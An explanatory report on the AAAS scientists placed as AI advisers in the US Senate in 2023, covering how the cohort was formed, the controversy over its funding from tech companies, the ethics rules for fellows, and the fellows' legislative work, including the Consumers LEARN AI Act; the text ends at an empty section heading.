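# The AAAS Rapid Response Cohort in AI: Scientists Placed in Congress to Advise on Artificial Intelligence

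## How AAAS created the AI cohort in the summer of 2023

The Rapid Response Cohort in AI is a group of scientists who spend a year on the staff of the US Congress, advising it on artificial intelligence. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1848 that publishes the journal *Science*, created the group in the summer of 2023. Its first six members started work in the Senate that autumn. The cohort is part of the much older and larger AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF), which supplied the training, the rules and the contacts with congressional offices.

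### How the fellowships work

The STPF began in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*, and AAAS now runs it with about 30 partner scientific societies. Most fellows now go to the executive branch rather than Congress. The 2023-24 class had 276 scientists and engineers, including the six AI fellows, according to AAAS's announcement of the AI cohort (AAAS, 2023). In that class, 237 fellows went to 19 executive branch agencies and departments, 38 went to Congress, and one went to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and training body of the federal courts.

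Congress does not pay its fellows. According to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), outside bodies sponsor people, often in mid-career, to work as congressional staff. For congressional fellows in the STPF, the sponsor is usually a partner society. AAAS sponsored only two legislative placements in 2023, compared with more than 150 in the executive branch. In a typical partner arrangement, described in the Biophysical Society's *Congressional Fellowship*, the society provides a salary, a travel stipend and an allowance for health insurance, and AAAS administers the programme.

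AAAS recruits, selects and places fellows, as its *Expectations of STPF Staff* sets out, and gives every new fellow an intensive orientation in September. Fellows bound for Congress then interview with offices. Johnson (2023), writing for the American Physical Society, describes the same sequence for that society's fellows, who attend two weeks of orientation, interview on Capitol Hill and then choose an office. Applicants to AAAS sign an agreement, *Step 7*, under which they must be "free agents" in accepting or refusing a placement. They may work for either party in either chamber, and a fellow who wrote about the process for the American Geophysical Union found that offices were keen to have them (AGU, 2023). In her slides, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Kiri Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist in the first AI cohort, counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows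 for about 90 openings, so more than half of the interested offices would have gone without a fellow.

Once placed, fellows owe loyalty to their host office, not their sponsor. The AAAS agreement requires fellows who come from a company to resign, because a sabbatical or temporary leave would maintain their tie to the company. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellowship must mainly serve the fellow's education, and the supervising senator must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. The committee also bars fellows funded mainly by one company or industry from working on issues that involve that funder's interests.

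A fellow's work depends on the kind of office. Each member of Congress has a personal office, and each committee has separate staff for each party. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* treats the two as different kinds of work, with senators acting individually through personal offices and collectively through committees. A fellow in a personal office follows one member's interests, which may mean working on both AI and aviation in the same day. A committee fellow covers a narrower field but is more closely involved in hearings and the line-by-line work on bills.

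### Why Congress borrows its experts

Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to give lawmakers early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology. Over two decades the OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143. Many members thought its reports were balanced and authoritative. Critics said that the reports came too slowly for the legislative calendar and that some showed bias. The most damaging complaint was that other agencies could do the same job.

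Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, and the agency closed on 29 September, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly require an appropriation and a new governing board. The House approved $6.0 million for this in 2019, but the final act included no money for it.

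Part of the work moved to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which opened a science and technology team in 2019. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's June 2026 article *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Between 1994 and 2015, the GAO and the Congressional Research Service had each lost about a third of their employees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important" and 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had.

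The House employed slightly more people in 2023 (9,247) than in 1977 (8,831), according to the Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (2023). But among staff working for members, the balance shifted from committees, where one would expect specialists to build up, to personal offices.

Low pay and tight budgets make it hard for Congress to keep experts. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Politico, December 2023), Brendan Bordelon quotes Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, another programme that places technologists on congressional staff. Moore said that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third manage to. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office took one of the AI fellows, called congressional offices "woefully underfunded and understaffed". A fellow gives such an office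 an expert without adding to its payroll.

A fellow is still a poor substitute for an agency like the OTA, which wrote long studies that committees could share. A fellow advises one office, can read a draft bill the same afternoon, and needs permission to publish anything about the work. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, also told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress gains little lasting knowledge. This objection applies to the AI cohort, whose members signed up for a single year.

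### From a dinner in July to the Senate in October

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next summer Congress urgently wanted advice. Ambrose (2023), writing for the American Physical Society that August, described "a frenzy of activity on Capitol Hill". At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Josh Hawley had compared AI to the atomic bomb, according to Kornberg and Kinsella's report for the Brennan Center. In June Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that he would develop AI legislation and hold a series of "insight forums" with experts, starting in September.

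The idea for the cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft who still advised technology companies. In July 2023 Mundie, a longtime AAAS member, had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the society's chief executive. Mundie told Bordelon that he asked Parikh whether the class of fellows about to start had any focus on AI. AAAS seldom builds a fellowship around one issue, but Mundie thought AI deserved an exception, and called the interest in AI legislation a "once in a hundred years phenomenon". His main argument was that AAAS assembled only one class a year, so Congress would have no specialists to advise it until the next class started in September 2024.

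The congressional calendar supports his point about timing, perhaps more strongly than he put it. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the 118th ended in January 2025. Fellows who arrived in September 2024 and spent their first weeks in orientation would have had about three months left, with a general election in the middle. But he exaggerated the shortage of specialists. Congress already had some, though it needed more of them soon. Bordelon found TechCongress fellows already working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune. Two of the senators who would take AAAS's AI fellows, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, already had AI fellows from another programme.

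Parikh agreed. The dinner must have taken place in the first three weeks of July, because AAAS emailed its call for candidates on 21 July. Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist and former fellow, forwarded the full email to colleagues the same day (Ahearn 2023, *Urgent*). The email set a deadline of 5 August and a start date of 1 September, and asked for applications, nominations and any useful connections.

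It also listed a wide range of fields, from machine learning and robotics to psychology, economics and political science. Applicants needed a doctorate, a master's degree with three years of experience, or a bachelor's with five. Ahearn pointed out to her colleagues that the regular fellowship required a PhD. The looser rule made little difference, since five of the six people chosen had doctorates.

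More than 130 people applied in those two weeks, about 22 for each place. One of them was Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and was teaching machine learning at Oregon State University. A panel interviewed her over Zoom on 15 August, ten days after the deadline. She received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. She had twelve days to prepare, close to the two weeks that AAAS said fellows had to wrap up their lives and, in most cases, move their households.

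She landed two days before the STPF's regular orientation, which ran from 1 to 18 September. AAAS had to find money and people, but it already had a training course about to begin, a set of rules, and offices that knew the programme, which probably explains much of the speed. Even so, Rashada Alexander, who directed the STPF, said this was the first time in half a century that AAAS had brought funding and talented applicants together so quickly.

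Despite the rush, the fellows missed the start of the autumn's AI forums and hearings. In its July call, AAAS had offered Congress embedded experts from September, but most of the six fellows started in the first week of October. Schumer held his first forum on 13 September, with more than 60 senators and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft attending (Akin, 2023). The Senate Banking Committee, which one of the fellows was about to join, held its hearing on AI in finance on 20 September. The second forum, on 24 October, was the first that the fellows could have helped an office prepare for.

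### The announcement and the stated aims

AAAS announced the cohort publicly on 5 October 2023. Its alumni had heard the new group discussed at an online meeting the month before, according to the STPF Alumni Network's *Sep-Oct 2023* (2023) newsletter.

Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), an entry in an online tracker of AI policy, is dated 5 September and describes the six as already at work in their offices. That date is almost certainly too early, and may be a slip for 5 October. On 5 September the STPF orientation had almost two weeks to run, and Akin's October newsletter printed the same paragraph, still calling the appointments "recent". Bordelon writes that AAAS placed the fellows in October, which agrees with AAAS's own account. In any case, the cohort dates from 2023, not 2024. Its members belonged to the 2023-24 class, because Mundie had not wanted to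 wait for the class of September 2024.

In its announcement, AAAS said the fellows would give guidance on AI ethics, information integrity, intellectual property, human rights and algorithmic risk. They would also help members and their staff understand how AI works in principle and what technical, economic and social problems its spread might bring. In the same release, Mundie gave a broader list that included national security, health care, education, transportation and jobs.

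These aims are loose. They do not commit the fellows to a position on whether Congress should regulate AI, which suits a programme that places people with both parties, and they include no target for judging the cohort later. Supporters and opponents of regulation could both accept Parikh's version, that the fellows would help policy enable the greatest advances in AI "while ensuring benefits for all". AAAS credited a consortium of foundations, corporations and individuals with funding the cohort, but its release named none of them.

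## Who paid for the first cohort, and the dispute over company money

The donors' names came out two months after AAAS announced the cohort, when Bordelon reported on 3 December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had contributed. AAAS told him that the companies had supplied roughly 35 percent of the money and that foundations, nonprofits and individual donors had supplied the rest. All five companies had a direct interest in any AI laws the fellows' host offices might write.

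### Where the money came from

Host agencies in the executive branch support their fellows' placements, which is why that side of the STPF has grown, according to *Jacobs + You = Fellows Forever*, an AAAS fundraising appeal. Placements in Congress need outside donors. Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of the chip company Qualcomm, and his wife Joan had pledged $2 million toward an endowment for more congressional placements once the STPF raised $5 million. AAAS had raised two-thirds of that $5 million by December 2023, but Mundie wanted fellows within weeks.

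So Mundie wrote to his friends, many of whom, he told Bordelon, "run these companies". He said he left it to them what to do, and they had their companies consider making a gift. He also gave a "small amount" himself. Mundie was not a neutral go-between, since he still advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and worked on the company's quantum computing project. He was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI, which had a $13 billion partnership with Microsoft. Mundie insisted that the fellowship was entirely his own initiative and that he had not discussed it beforehand with any company he worked with. An OpenAI spokesperson also said he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment.

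Bordelon named one other donor, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places its own AI fellows in Congress. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon gave $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to help AAAS get started. The gift brought in a second controversy, over congressional AI fellows paid for through Horizon by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to an earlier Politico report, summarized in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, each had one, and Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that this network would turn Congress toward the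 long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would bind companies now. Bordelon therefore counted Horizon among the nonprofit donors with significant ties to the tech industry.

Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, called the arrangement a "unique funding consortium". The wider STPF gets the vast majority of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, and none of the five companies funded it that year. Google and OpenAI said they had never given AAAS a grant before.

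Bordelon's report did not include the total, each company's share, or the names of the remaining foundations and individuals, and AAAS does not seem to have published them since. Stipends at comparable fellowships give a sense of the scale. The American Institute of Physics offered its congressional fellows $86,100 a year in about 2023. A University of Michigan funding notice, *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships*, lists a stipend of $89,000 for the AAAS fellowship, subject to variation. The American Mathematical Society offered $100,479 for 2024-25. At those rates, six fellows would cost about $517,000 to $603,000 in stipends. Thirty-five percent of that is $181,000 to $211,000, or around $40,000 per company. This rough estimate leaves out health insurance, travel and AAAS's own costs.

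These sums are tiny by Washington standards. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. $40,000 is hardly an attempt to buy the Senate, but it is also a low price for helping to fund the only AI specialist some of these offices may have had.

### The case against

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission on AI, told Bordelon that tech firms had unprecedented wealth and a long record of using it to gain an unfair advantage. Bordelon also reported that tech experts feared Congress would be distracted from protecting the public against biased, discriminatory or inaccurate AI systems. This could happen even if fellows gave sincere advice, because they can still spend the year on the questions that matter most to the people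 who build AI.

Tim Stretton, who directed POGO's work on congressional oversight, thought the money and Mundie's extensive involvement together suggested an improper level of industry influence. He said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. One of the six fellows did work for the Senate Banking Committee, which makes the comparison closer. It is still inexact, because the banks in Stretton's example pay for the staff outright, while the AI companies contributed about a third of a pool that AAAS controlled. But most people would probably also object to banks paying a third of a Banking Committee staffer's salary.

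POGO had already found fellows in this position. Its second investigation of the subject, in 2018, described a fellow on the Senate energy committee who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society, an AAAS partner. He worked on a large energy bill while the society was lobbying for nuclear measures that became part of it, and he later joined the committee's staff. POGO objected that the bill would probably have benefited the society's members, which gave his work on it at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. It did not accuse the society of using him to manipulate the bill.

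In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, testimony to a House committee, Stretton answered the obvious objection that there is little point in having an expert who may not work on his own subject. Stretton argued that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to supply offices with free labor. That argument fits the AI cohort particularly badly, because Mundie had pitched the cohort as a way to get specialists advising Congress, and AAAS announced it in much the same terms.

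Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center tech policy group, was more divided. He was harshest about a different programme, at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which listed its two tech fellows as "presented by" Google and Facebook. Graves called this probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. He thought it "suboptimal" for Congress to rely on tech fellows at all, particularly when companies pay and the fellows work on issues in which those companies have a clear interest. But he told Bordelon that fellowships like AAAS's were a "really valuable kind of stopgap" for committees that had lost their expertise. He saw them as the least bad option if Congress would not pay for permanent staff.

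### The replies

MacKenzie defended AAAS by saying that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or which office a fellow joined. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they had given money to help Congress understand and regulate AI.

Mundie argued almost the opposite, that contact with the industry is good. He said that to make good policy at the "bleeding edge", you want to talk to the people doing the work, not people with opinions about it. The two defenses are compatible if a fellow knows the industry but has no obligations to it, and two of the six fellows had worked at big tech firms. But Mundie's point is about whom Congress should consult. A company's engineers can brief an office or testify at a hearing under the company's name, so everyone there knows who is paying them.

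Two of the host offices defended their independence. A spokesperson for Senator Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said no one should doubt that he would stand up to industry. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said that the senator "sets the policy direction of his office's tech work", and called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting and training experts. The other four offices did not respond to Bordelon. Fellows have no vote, and senators can ignore their advice. That limits a fellow's influence over an office's general direction more than over technical details, where the fellow may be the only person who can tell whether a claim is right. Wyden's aide seemed to see this problem, and said that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

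The best argument for the fellows is that offices without them turn to tech companies for technical advice. Before he founded TechCongress, Travis Moore was legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman and had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill. He told Bordelon that no one in Congress could answer his questions, so he went to a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Offices still get technical advice from company-sponsored briefings, according to Transformer's 2026 article. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, described how a tech industry nonprofit took a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. An office with its own expert can better judge what it hears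 on such a trip. Moore made this case for TechCongress's fellows, saying their knowledge makes them "firmer checks on special interests".

This is a good argument for having fellows, but it does not show that AI companies should pay for them. TechCongress shows that they do not have to. It began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by December 2023 it had spent two years as an independent nonprofit that took no corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. The Ford Foundation's grant record, *Techcongress Foundation*, shows $615,000 approved in November 2023, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* shows another $250,000 awarded in September 2024. The Ford grant alone would have covered the estimated stipends of all six AAAS fellows. TechCongress has not had to stay small either, and placed 15 technologists in Congress in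 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

AAAS was in a hurry, which gave it an excuse for taking company money that it would not have in later years. It raised its money over a single summer, and the cohort might not have started in 2023 if the companies had not been willing to give quickly.

TechCongress also avoids fellowships built around one technology. Moore called it a "red flag" when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. Funding is another reason for caution, because a fellowship about one technology will naturally appeal to donors who sell it. TechCongress later made an exception, advertising an AI Safety Fellowship in 2024 with a stipend of $190,000 for people to work in executive agencies. It described this as a stopgap that it would not repeat. Its congressional fellows still work on a broad range of subjects, including AI, cybersecurity, export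 controls and energy.

### What the rules prevent

Company money could affect a fellow's work in several ways, and the rules deal with some much better than others.

They are strongest on selection and placement. AAAS and the companies agree that the companies had no say, and no one has produced evidence otherwise. But MacKenzie's assurance was only about the companies. Bordelon wrote that Mundie had "substantially coordinated" the fellowship, but did not report whether he had any part in choosing the fellows. Steering a fellow into a particular office would be harder than influencing selection, because fellows choose among the offices that want them.

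Under AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, which applicants sign, fellows also "may not provide special considerations of any kind to any external entity" that sponsors them, including AAAS and anyone else who contributes to their pay. Sponsors must avoid conflicts of interest and even the appearance of them. Anyone who comes from a company has to resign first. Pooling the money probably helped too. If the five companies gave equal amounts, each covered about 7 percent of the cost, so no fellow depended on any one of them.

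The rules on personal finances are looser. Fellows must disclose financial interests that could bias their work, but a conflict does not disqualify them, and the agreement does not require them to sell shares. The public would probably never learn of such shares, because the Senate requires financial disclosure reports only from fellows paid above a threshold. That threshold was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021) and $150,160 in 2025, and stipends at comparable fellowships were far lower. POGO was stricter when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It discussed only employment matters such as pay with its fellows, and sometimes had them sell assets or withdraw from particular work. AAAS staff, by contrast, send funders an annual report of activities. This is normal for a grant-funded organization, though it is not clear whether the five companies received one.

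The rules are weakest on the choice of topic. The companies did not pick the bills that fellows worked on, but they paid for advice specifically on AI, which is their business. The Senate Ethics Committee bars fellows from working on a funder's issues only when one company or industry "primarily" funds them. The AI companies' 35 percent share falls short of that on any ordinary reading.

The companies and Horizon together probably supplied more than half of the money. For their share to be half or less, the whole budget would have had to be at least $1 million, or about $167,000 per fellow, which is nearly twice a typical stipend. Even if they did supply more than half, the rule would probably not have applied, because Horizon is a nonprofit and does not sell AI.

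But the committee's guidance is inconsistent. In its answers to common questions, the committee drops the word "primarily" and says that a fellow funded by an outside entity may not work on issues related to that entity's interests. Read literally, this would have kept the AI fellows from working on AI at all, if the companies count as funders. The "entity" could instead be AAAS, which passed the money on. It is unclear whether any host office asked the committee which reading was right.

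Public disclosure would not have settled the dispute over funding. On the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' form for outside-funded fellows, the *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), a senator enters the fellow's pay and the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". For an AI fellow, the senator could apparently name only AAAS. POGO pointed out in 2018 that no rule required fellowship programmes to reveal their own donors. It also found that only half of the 26 Senate fellows AAAS had helped to place in 2017-18 had submitted both required ethics forms. Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit an office in Washington.

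Under the House Ethics Committee's broader rule, a fellow's duties should not directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. But the House kept no records of its fellows when Stretton testified, so outsiders could not check whether the rule was being followed.

The AAAS agreement also sets no conditions on later jobs. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason to please it now. Stretton proposed that Congress bar former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year, but they could still take other jobs in the industry. The incentive exists no matter who pays the stipend, so TechCongress's fellows could face it too.

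There is no public evidence that company money changed any AI fellow's advice. Bordelon, writing about two months after the fellows joined their offices, gave no example. POGO's older cases show fellows working on bills that would have helped their sponsors, but not that the bills changed as a result. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because fellows advise in private.

The critics have a stronger case about appearances. The Senate's guidance and AAAS's own agreement both require fellows to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. AAAS took money from AI companies to pay for congressional advice on AI, and announced the programme without naming the companies. It could have avoided much of the criticism by publishing the list of funders in October, and nearly all of it by refusing the companies' money.

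AAAS does not appear to have named the funders of any later cohort. In September 2025 it gave the programme its new name and invited nominations from industry and other sectors. The notice in Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) does not mention donors. The companies' share of the funding may have grown since 2023, or they may have stopped paying.

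## What the first six fellows did in the Senate

The six fellows worked in five senators' personal offices and on one committee. The table gives their training and earlier employers, mostly as Wagstaff lists them in her slides.

| Fellow | Training | Earlier employers | Host office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Booth | PhD in computer science, MIT | Google; University of Texas at Austin | Senate Banking Committee, Democratic staff |
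| Soribel Feliz | Master's degrees in public administration and economics, Syracuse | State Department; Meta; Microsoft | Bill Cassidy (Republican, Louisiana) |
| Cynthia Bailey Lee | PhD in computer science, UC San Diego | Stanford University | Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) |
| Kiri Wagstaff | PhD in computer science, Cornell | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Oregon State University | Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) |
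| Rebecca Voglewede | PhD, Tulane | National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders | Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) |
| Eoghan Stafford | PhD, UCLA | Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization | Ron Wyden (Democrat, Oregon) |

Four fellows worked for Democrats and two for Republicans. The fellows chose their own offices, so AAAS did not set that split. None worked in the House, which was a bigger gap because Democrats controlled the Senate, Republicans controlled the House, and any AI bill had to pass both.

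The fellows were well placed within the Senate. Heinrich and Rounds chaired its AI caucus (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*). With Schumer and Young, they also made up the working group that ran the nine AI Insight Forums (Orrick, *Senators release roadmap for federal AI policy*, 2024). An ordinary hearing has about three witnesses, but *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) reports that each forum brought in 20 or more experts to talk only to senators and staff.

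The working group published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024. It set out priorities such as research funding, worker training and case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) pointed out in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not propose a comprehensive AI law. Bailey Lee and Voglewede worked for two of the four senators behind the roadmap, but it is unclear what either contributed to it.

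### Daily work

Wagstaff has given the fullest account of the job. She checked proposed AI bills for technical problems, suggested new bills, and met constituents, companies and federal agencies to hear what they wanted. She told Oregon State University that she also attended hearings and briefings and asked agencies where they needed more money or new laws. Kelly is a former astronaut and Wagstaff had come from NASA, so she also worked on aviation and commercial space.

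Wagstaff also trained Kelly's staff to use AI in the office, but was cautious about it herself. Nicola Jones interviewed her that spring for the *Nature* article *The US Congress is taking on AI* (Jones, 2024). Jones recalled on her blog that Wagstaff would not let her use the AI service OtterAI to transcribe the conversation, out of concern that the company might train its AI on the recording.

Booth's account covers policy more than routine and has a narrower focus, as one would expect from a committee fellow. She worked on financial services and consumer protection and came away with detailed views about which regulator has which powers.

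### The Consumers LEARN AI Act

The best-documented product of the cohort is a bill on consumer education. Wagstaff listed ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly gave feedback and set the priorities. One of the ideas that went forward was AI literacy, meaning that ordinary people should know what AI products can and cannot do. Wagstaff's favorite example is the lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. By early 2026, a database she cites listed 891 legal decisions mentioning problems with generative AI.

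She modeled the idea on the government's financial literacy campaigns and noted that the federal website consumer.gov had nothing on AI. She had written research papers and proposals but never a bill, and remembers wondering whether there was a flowchart for writing one.

Kelly's office then needed a Republican to lead the bill with him, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle it. Wagstaff lists some of the replies they received, including "Sorry, you're not on Commerce" and "Can you make it cost $0?" One office might have co-sponsored the bill but did not want to lead it, and another was focusing on a different AI topic. Rounds agreed to lead. Voglewede was in his office, but Wagstaff does not say in her talks that a connection between the two fellows played a part.

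Kelly and Rounds introduced the bill as S. 4838 on 30 July 2024, about a month before Wagstaff left Washington. Under the *Consumers LEARN AI Act*, the Government Accountability Office would have had 90 days to review existing federal AI literacy programs. The Secretary of Commerce would have had six months to write a national strategy, and another 120 days to produce materials for a public campaign on television, radio and the internet. The materials had to cover data privacy, legal questions and common AI scams, with specific guidance for five areas:

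- personal finance
- healthcare recommendations
- communication
- creative works
- business management

An outside organization would evaluate the campaign, and the bill authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for ten years.

The bill placed no duties on AI companies. According to its findings, consumer education can supplement, but not replace, developers' responsibility to make their products safe. *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy*, from Kelly's office, quotes an IBM vice president praising the bill. IBM, one of the cohort's funders, was endorsing a bill that a fellow had helped write and that required nothing of the industry, which is roughly what critics of the funding had worried about. But AARP, the lobby for older Americans, and the advocacy group Consumer Action also supported the bill, and Kelly decided which ideas to pursue. IBM was also not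 among the endorsers of the 2025 version that Kelly's office listed in *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*.

Representatives Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, and Marc Molinaro, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9673, on 19 September 2024. Wagstaff's fellowship had ended by then, but in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff traces the companion bill to earlier conversations with the House. LegiScan's *Consumers LEARN AI Act* shows that neither bill got out of committee. Both lapsed in January 2025.

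A similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024), S. 4596, got further. It proposed a one-year literacy campaign. Young and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it on 20 June, 40 days before Kelly and Rounds introduced theirs. The Commerce Committee reported it to the full Senate on 18 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Young and Schatz sat on the committee and Kelly and Rounds did not, which probably explains part of the difference.

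On 8 May 2025 the four senators introduced a combined bill, S. 1699, with Young as lead sponsor. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025) would create a five-year campaign. It dropped the national strategy and the outside evaluation, so the Commerce Department would measure the campaign's success itself. It also met one office's request for a $0 bill by authorizing no new money, so Commerce would have to pay for the campaign from its existing budget. FedScoop noted that House Republicans were then proposing to give the department $500 million for AI and modernization and to bar enforcement of state AI rules.

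The new bill gained two more sponsors in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk. They were John Cornyn, a Republican, and Blunt Rochester, who had led the House companion in 2024 before becoming a senator. Representative Nanette Barragán introduced an identical House bill, H.R. 7151, on 20 January 2026. It had made no progress by May, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*. In June 2026 LegiList showed no action on S. 1699 since its referral to the Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

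Congress would probably have had an AI literacy bill without Wagstaff. Young and Schatz introduced theirs first, and it was the only one to clear a committee. But she seems to have changed the content. S. 1699 defines AI consumer literacy almost word for word as S. 4838 did, except that "safe and responsible decisions" became "responsible decisions". It also keeps the earlier bill's list of AI tasks, its five areas for specific guidance and much of its help for small businesses. These passages are not Wagstaff's work alone. She describes the bill as a team's work, and she thanked four of Kelly's staff by name in her 2025 talk.

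### Old laws and new ones

Members of Congress introduced more than 300 AI-related bills during the 118th Congress, according to Oregon State University's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Expert in the U.S. Congress*. Few became law. Wagstaff's list of what passed includes:

- a pilot program for refueling aircraft with AI, and AI for Navy shipyards
- rewards for people who find flaws in the Defense Department's AI, and a prize competition for watermarking AI content
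- AI to improve airport safety and train air traffic controllers
- a study of AI in the oversight of nuclear reactors
- the use of AI to detect new drugs

Most of these provisions were part of larger laws on defense, aviation and other subjects. Wagstaff sums up the list as "No AI regulation action".

This is consistent with Jones, who wrote that federal lawmakers had passed 23 AI-related bills since 2016, because a law can relate to AI without regulating it, such as one directing the Navy to try AI in its shipyards. Wagstaff does not claim the enacted provisions as her own work, even those on aviation, a subject she covered for Kelly.

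The next Congress went a little further with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which bans posting intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. In February 2026, Wagstaff was still telling audiences that there was "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)".

Booth disagrees with Wagstaff, or at least counts different laws, in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*. The two-page paper summarizes a talk to the AAAI, the main American society for AI researchers, and the society published it in April 2025. Booth calls it a common misconception that AI is not meaningfully regulated. American laws usually do not mention particular technologies, so many old ones apply to AI. Wagstaff counted new laws written for AI, while Booth considered all the laws that already bind the people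 who use it.

Her main example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed largely to help women get credit. The act requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan or offered a worse interest rate. Booth concludes that this "effectively precludes" lenders from using deep learning to support credit decisions. Presumably she reasons that a deep learning system computes its answer from a vast number of numerical weights, so a lender cannot simply read the reason for a refusal from them and give the explanation the act requires.

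Booth's reading goes further than the rule she describes. The act requires an explanation but does not prescribe a particular kind of model. Researchers can estimate which facts about an applicant most influenced a model's answer, and a lender could give those facts as its reasons. Whether the law rules out deep learning then depends on whether such estimates are accurate enough to count as the real explanation, which Booth does not address in the paper.

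Booth also points out gaps in the law. Banks often rent their AI and cloud computing from technology companies, but Booth writes that only five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these vendors. One of the two that cannot is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If a vendor's model handled mortgage applications badly, the agency could question the companies it supervises but could not inspect the vendor. Booth recommends that Congress give the agency the same authority as the other five, a solution she calls "simple."

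She also proposes creating a data protection agency, or a data protection bureau within the Federal Trade Commission, and updating the law on practices that harm one group more than another. She then discusses *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024, during her fellowship year. Relying on old laws to govern AI is now riskier, because an agency that reads a 1974 statute to cover a new technology can no longer expect judges to defer to it.

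Booth's proposals are the kind of specific, technical advice that AAAS had promised Congress. The paper does not show whether the Banking Committee took up any of them.

### The other fellows, and what came next

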